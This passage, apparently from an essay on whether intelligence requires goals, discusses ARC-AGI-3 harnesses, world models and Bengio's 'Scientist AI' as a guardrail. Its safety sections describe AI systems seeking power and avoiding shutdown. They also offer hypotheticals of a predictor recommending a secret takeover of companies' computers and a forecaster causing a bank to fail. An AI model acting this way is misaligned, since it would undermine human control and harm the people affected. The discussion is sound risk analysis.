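This experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the classifier saw only the networks' stored numbers. It did not see their activity while they worked, which Arghal and colleagues used with some success. The problem with the cheese is also less serious for someone who can intervene. By devaluing one kind of pellet, Adams and Dickinson showed that their rats were pressing for that kind and not for food in general. An experimenter could do the same with two cheeses. No series of experiments will rule out every possible description of a goal, but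 the same is true of most things scientists measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. They cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had got through a task. Someone looking for a representation of the reward in those mice might miss what was guiding them. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, so in practice they disagree fairly little with people who use such measures.

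### Games without instructions

All the models in these tests were given a goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, makes ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out the goal. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares, its progress through the levels and the available controls, such as direction keys or clicks on a square. The player isn't told what the shapes stand for, what the controls do or how to complete a level.

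*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games test a player's ability to explore, model how the game works, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there. People learn much about a game's rules and its aim at the same time, so *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) had players think aloud to record how they discovered both as they played.

People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released them in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* reports that researchers have since designed harnesses that perform strongly on the public games. A harness is the program around a model that controls things like its memory and tools, so a high score may depend heavily on the harness as well as the model.

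This progress is good evidence that machines can learn to act well in unfamiliar worlds, though it would be stronger if the designers of the harnesses couldn't have studied the games beforehand. The progress also makes it harder to defend Sutton's 2026 claim that no AI system could learn a model of the world and plan with it. He could answer that completing a level doesn't prove the player has a model, and the orbit experiment gives some reason for that caution.

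These results are not evidence of intelligence without goals, though. The models in such systems have usually been trained with rewards, and every level has a winning condition that its makers chose. Players get credit only for completed levels, and less if they use more actions than people needed. A player that pushed a coloured block around for its own sake, as a bumblebee rolls a ball, would score nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the player must set a goal from its "own intrinsic drive" and clues in the game, but a player that pursued any goal other than the makers' would fail. The term "goal acquisition", from the foundation's earlier report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes the task better.

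A closer parallel to free exploration would be a machine version of Tolman and Honzik's experiment. Researchers could let a system explore a game with no levels or score, then add a winning condition and see whether it does better than a system new to the game. The agents that learned Atari games from curiosity rewards come close to the first half of this experiment, although they had a reward.

### A machine that explains but doesn't act

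The difference between modelling the world and pursuing goals also matters for safety. Many researchers worry that a capable AI system would seek power even if nobody wanted it to. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers or influence, and a system that people have switched off usually can't achieve its goal. A system that plans well may therefore try to gain power and avoid being switched off in order to achieve its goal. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for this kind of danger. Hawkins replies that a machine with a model of the world but no drives would have no reason to want power.

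In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design based on a similar idea. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but not act. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty to avoid overconfident answers.

Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the existing evidence. One has a probability of 0.7 and implies that 1 per cent of patients will suffer serious harm. The other has a probability of 0.3 and implies that 20 per cent will. A system that adopted the more likely theory would put the risk at 1 per cent, while one that weighted both theories by their probabilities would put it at 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7 per cent.

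Bengio and colleagues think such a system could help scientists and also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if that probability was too high. If the limit were 5 per cent, the drug would pass if the system considered only the likelier theory, but fail if it considered both.

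### From predicting to acting

One objection is that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, presents this as an advantage of world models. Once a system has learned how its surroundings respond to actions, people can give it new goals or rewards without retraining it from scratch. *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict the results of possible actions on a web page before choosing one. It did much better than systems that only reacted to each page, although the errors in such predictions grow as the model predicts further ahead.

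A predictor can become an agent without anyone giving it a goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the same training can teach a model to predict both what follows an action and which action comes next. If the training text includes records of people using computers, the model can predict what a user would click on, and a short program can then make the click. The resulting system would tend to act as the people in the records did, including those who were trying to gain power.

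This objection is consistent with Hawkins's claim that the model has no drives of its own, but it means that the model's safety depends on who can use it and what they connect it to.

There is also strong demand for systems that act, for example by booking a flight rather than only predicting what would happen if someone booked it. Richens and colleagues describe following instructions as the kind of goal-directed behaviour people typically want from AI agents. Bengio and colleagues allow for this demand with their guardrail, which would be useful even if other people kept building agents. But the guardrail's safety would depend partly on what people decided to count as harm and how much risk they chose to accept.

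A question can also direct behavior much as a goal does. Suppose a researcher asks the Scientist AI which of three plans is most likely to produce a cure within five years. It gives the first a probability of 0.2, the second 0.3, and the third, which involves secretly taking over several companies' computers, 0.4, so the truthful answer is the third plan. The machine has no goal of taking over anything, but a person or program that always followed its answers would behave much like an agent that did. Asking about harm as well would help, provided that the machine's predictions of harm are accurate and the person takes them into account.

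Another objection is that a scientist has to choose what to investigate. Suppose one experiment would show whether a drug works, another would show whether a beetle prefers shade, and the two possible answers are equally likely in each case. Each experiment would provide 1 bit of information, but we would choose the drug experiment because we care about the patients. We had the same kind of reason for caring more about the predator than about the leaves.

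A machine can do without preferences if people choose its questions, though it may work more slowly. A machine that chooses whatever will give it the most information over many years has an open-ended goal. More laboratories and computers would help it achieve that goal, so the worry that machines will seek power applies to curiosity too. A machine would have much less reason to seek power if it only ranked experiments people had proposed and looked no further ahead than the next one. How far ahead a system plans may therefore matter more than whether we call its drive curiosity or a goal.

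Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a high forecast would frighten customers into withdrawing their money, raising the chance of failure to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 2 per cent and 99 per cent would both be accurate. The average surprisal, a measure of prediction error, would be about 0.14 bits for the low forecast and 0.08 bits for the high one. A system trained to minimise the error in its published forecasts would therefore do slightly better by publishing the high forecast and causing the bank to fail.

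This problem doesn't arise while a base model learns from a fixed collection of text, because its guesses don't affect the text that comes next. It could arise if developers kept training a model on the results of its own public forecasts. Text prediction is therefore safer partly because it doesn't change the world, which Sutton saw as a weakness.

### Why a definition can't settle how a machine will behave

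People could use the same base model in all of the following ways.

| Use of the model | What determines the action | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| It answers questions about what would happen | The decision of the person who reads the answer | That person |
| It predicts the results of possible actions, and a program carries out the best one | The program's rule for scoring results | Whoever wrote the rule |
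| It predicts what a person would do next, and a program does it | The prediction | The people in the training text |
| Developers train it further by reward, then let it act | The policy it has learned | The reward or the user, though the model may have learned to pursue something else |

Someone who defines intelligence as modelling the world could call the model in every row intelligent, while someone who prefers McCarthy's definition might call the model in the first row only a useful part of an intelligent system. The two could still agree about everything each arrangement would do, because that depends on the training, the scoring rule, and the people and programs connected to the model.

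The definition of intelligence therefore can't settle whether intelligent machines will be dangerous. Adopting Hawkins's definition, on which intelligence is only modelling, would not change what an agent trained by reward does, so it doesn't show that intelligent machines will be harmless. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't show that they must be dangerous either. At most, it shows that a machine without goals shouldn't count as intelligent, and such a machine could still give someone a workable plan for taking over a company's computers.
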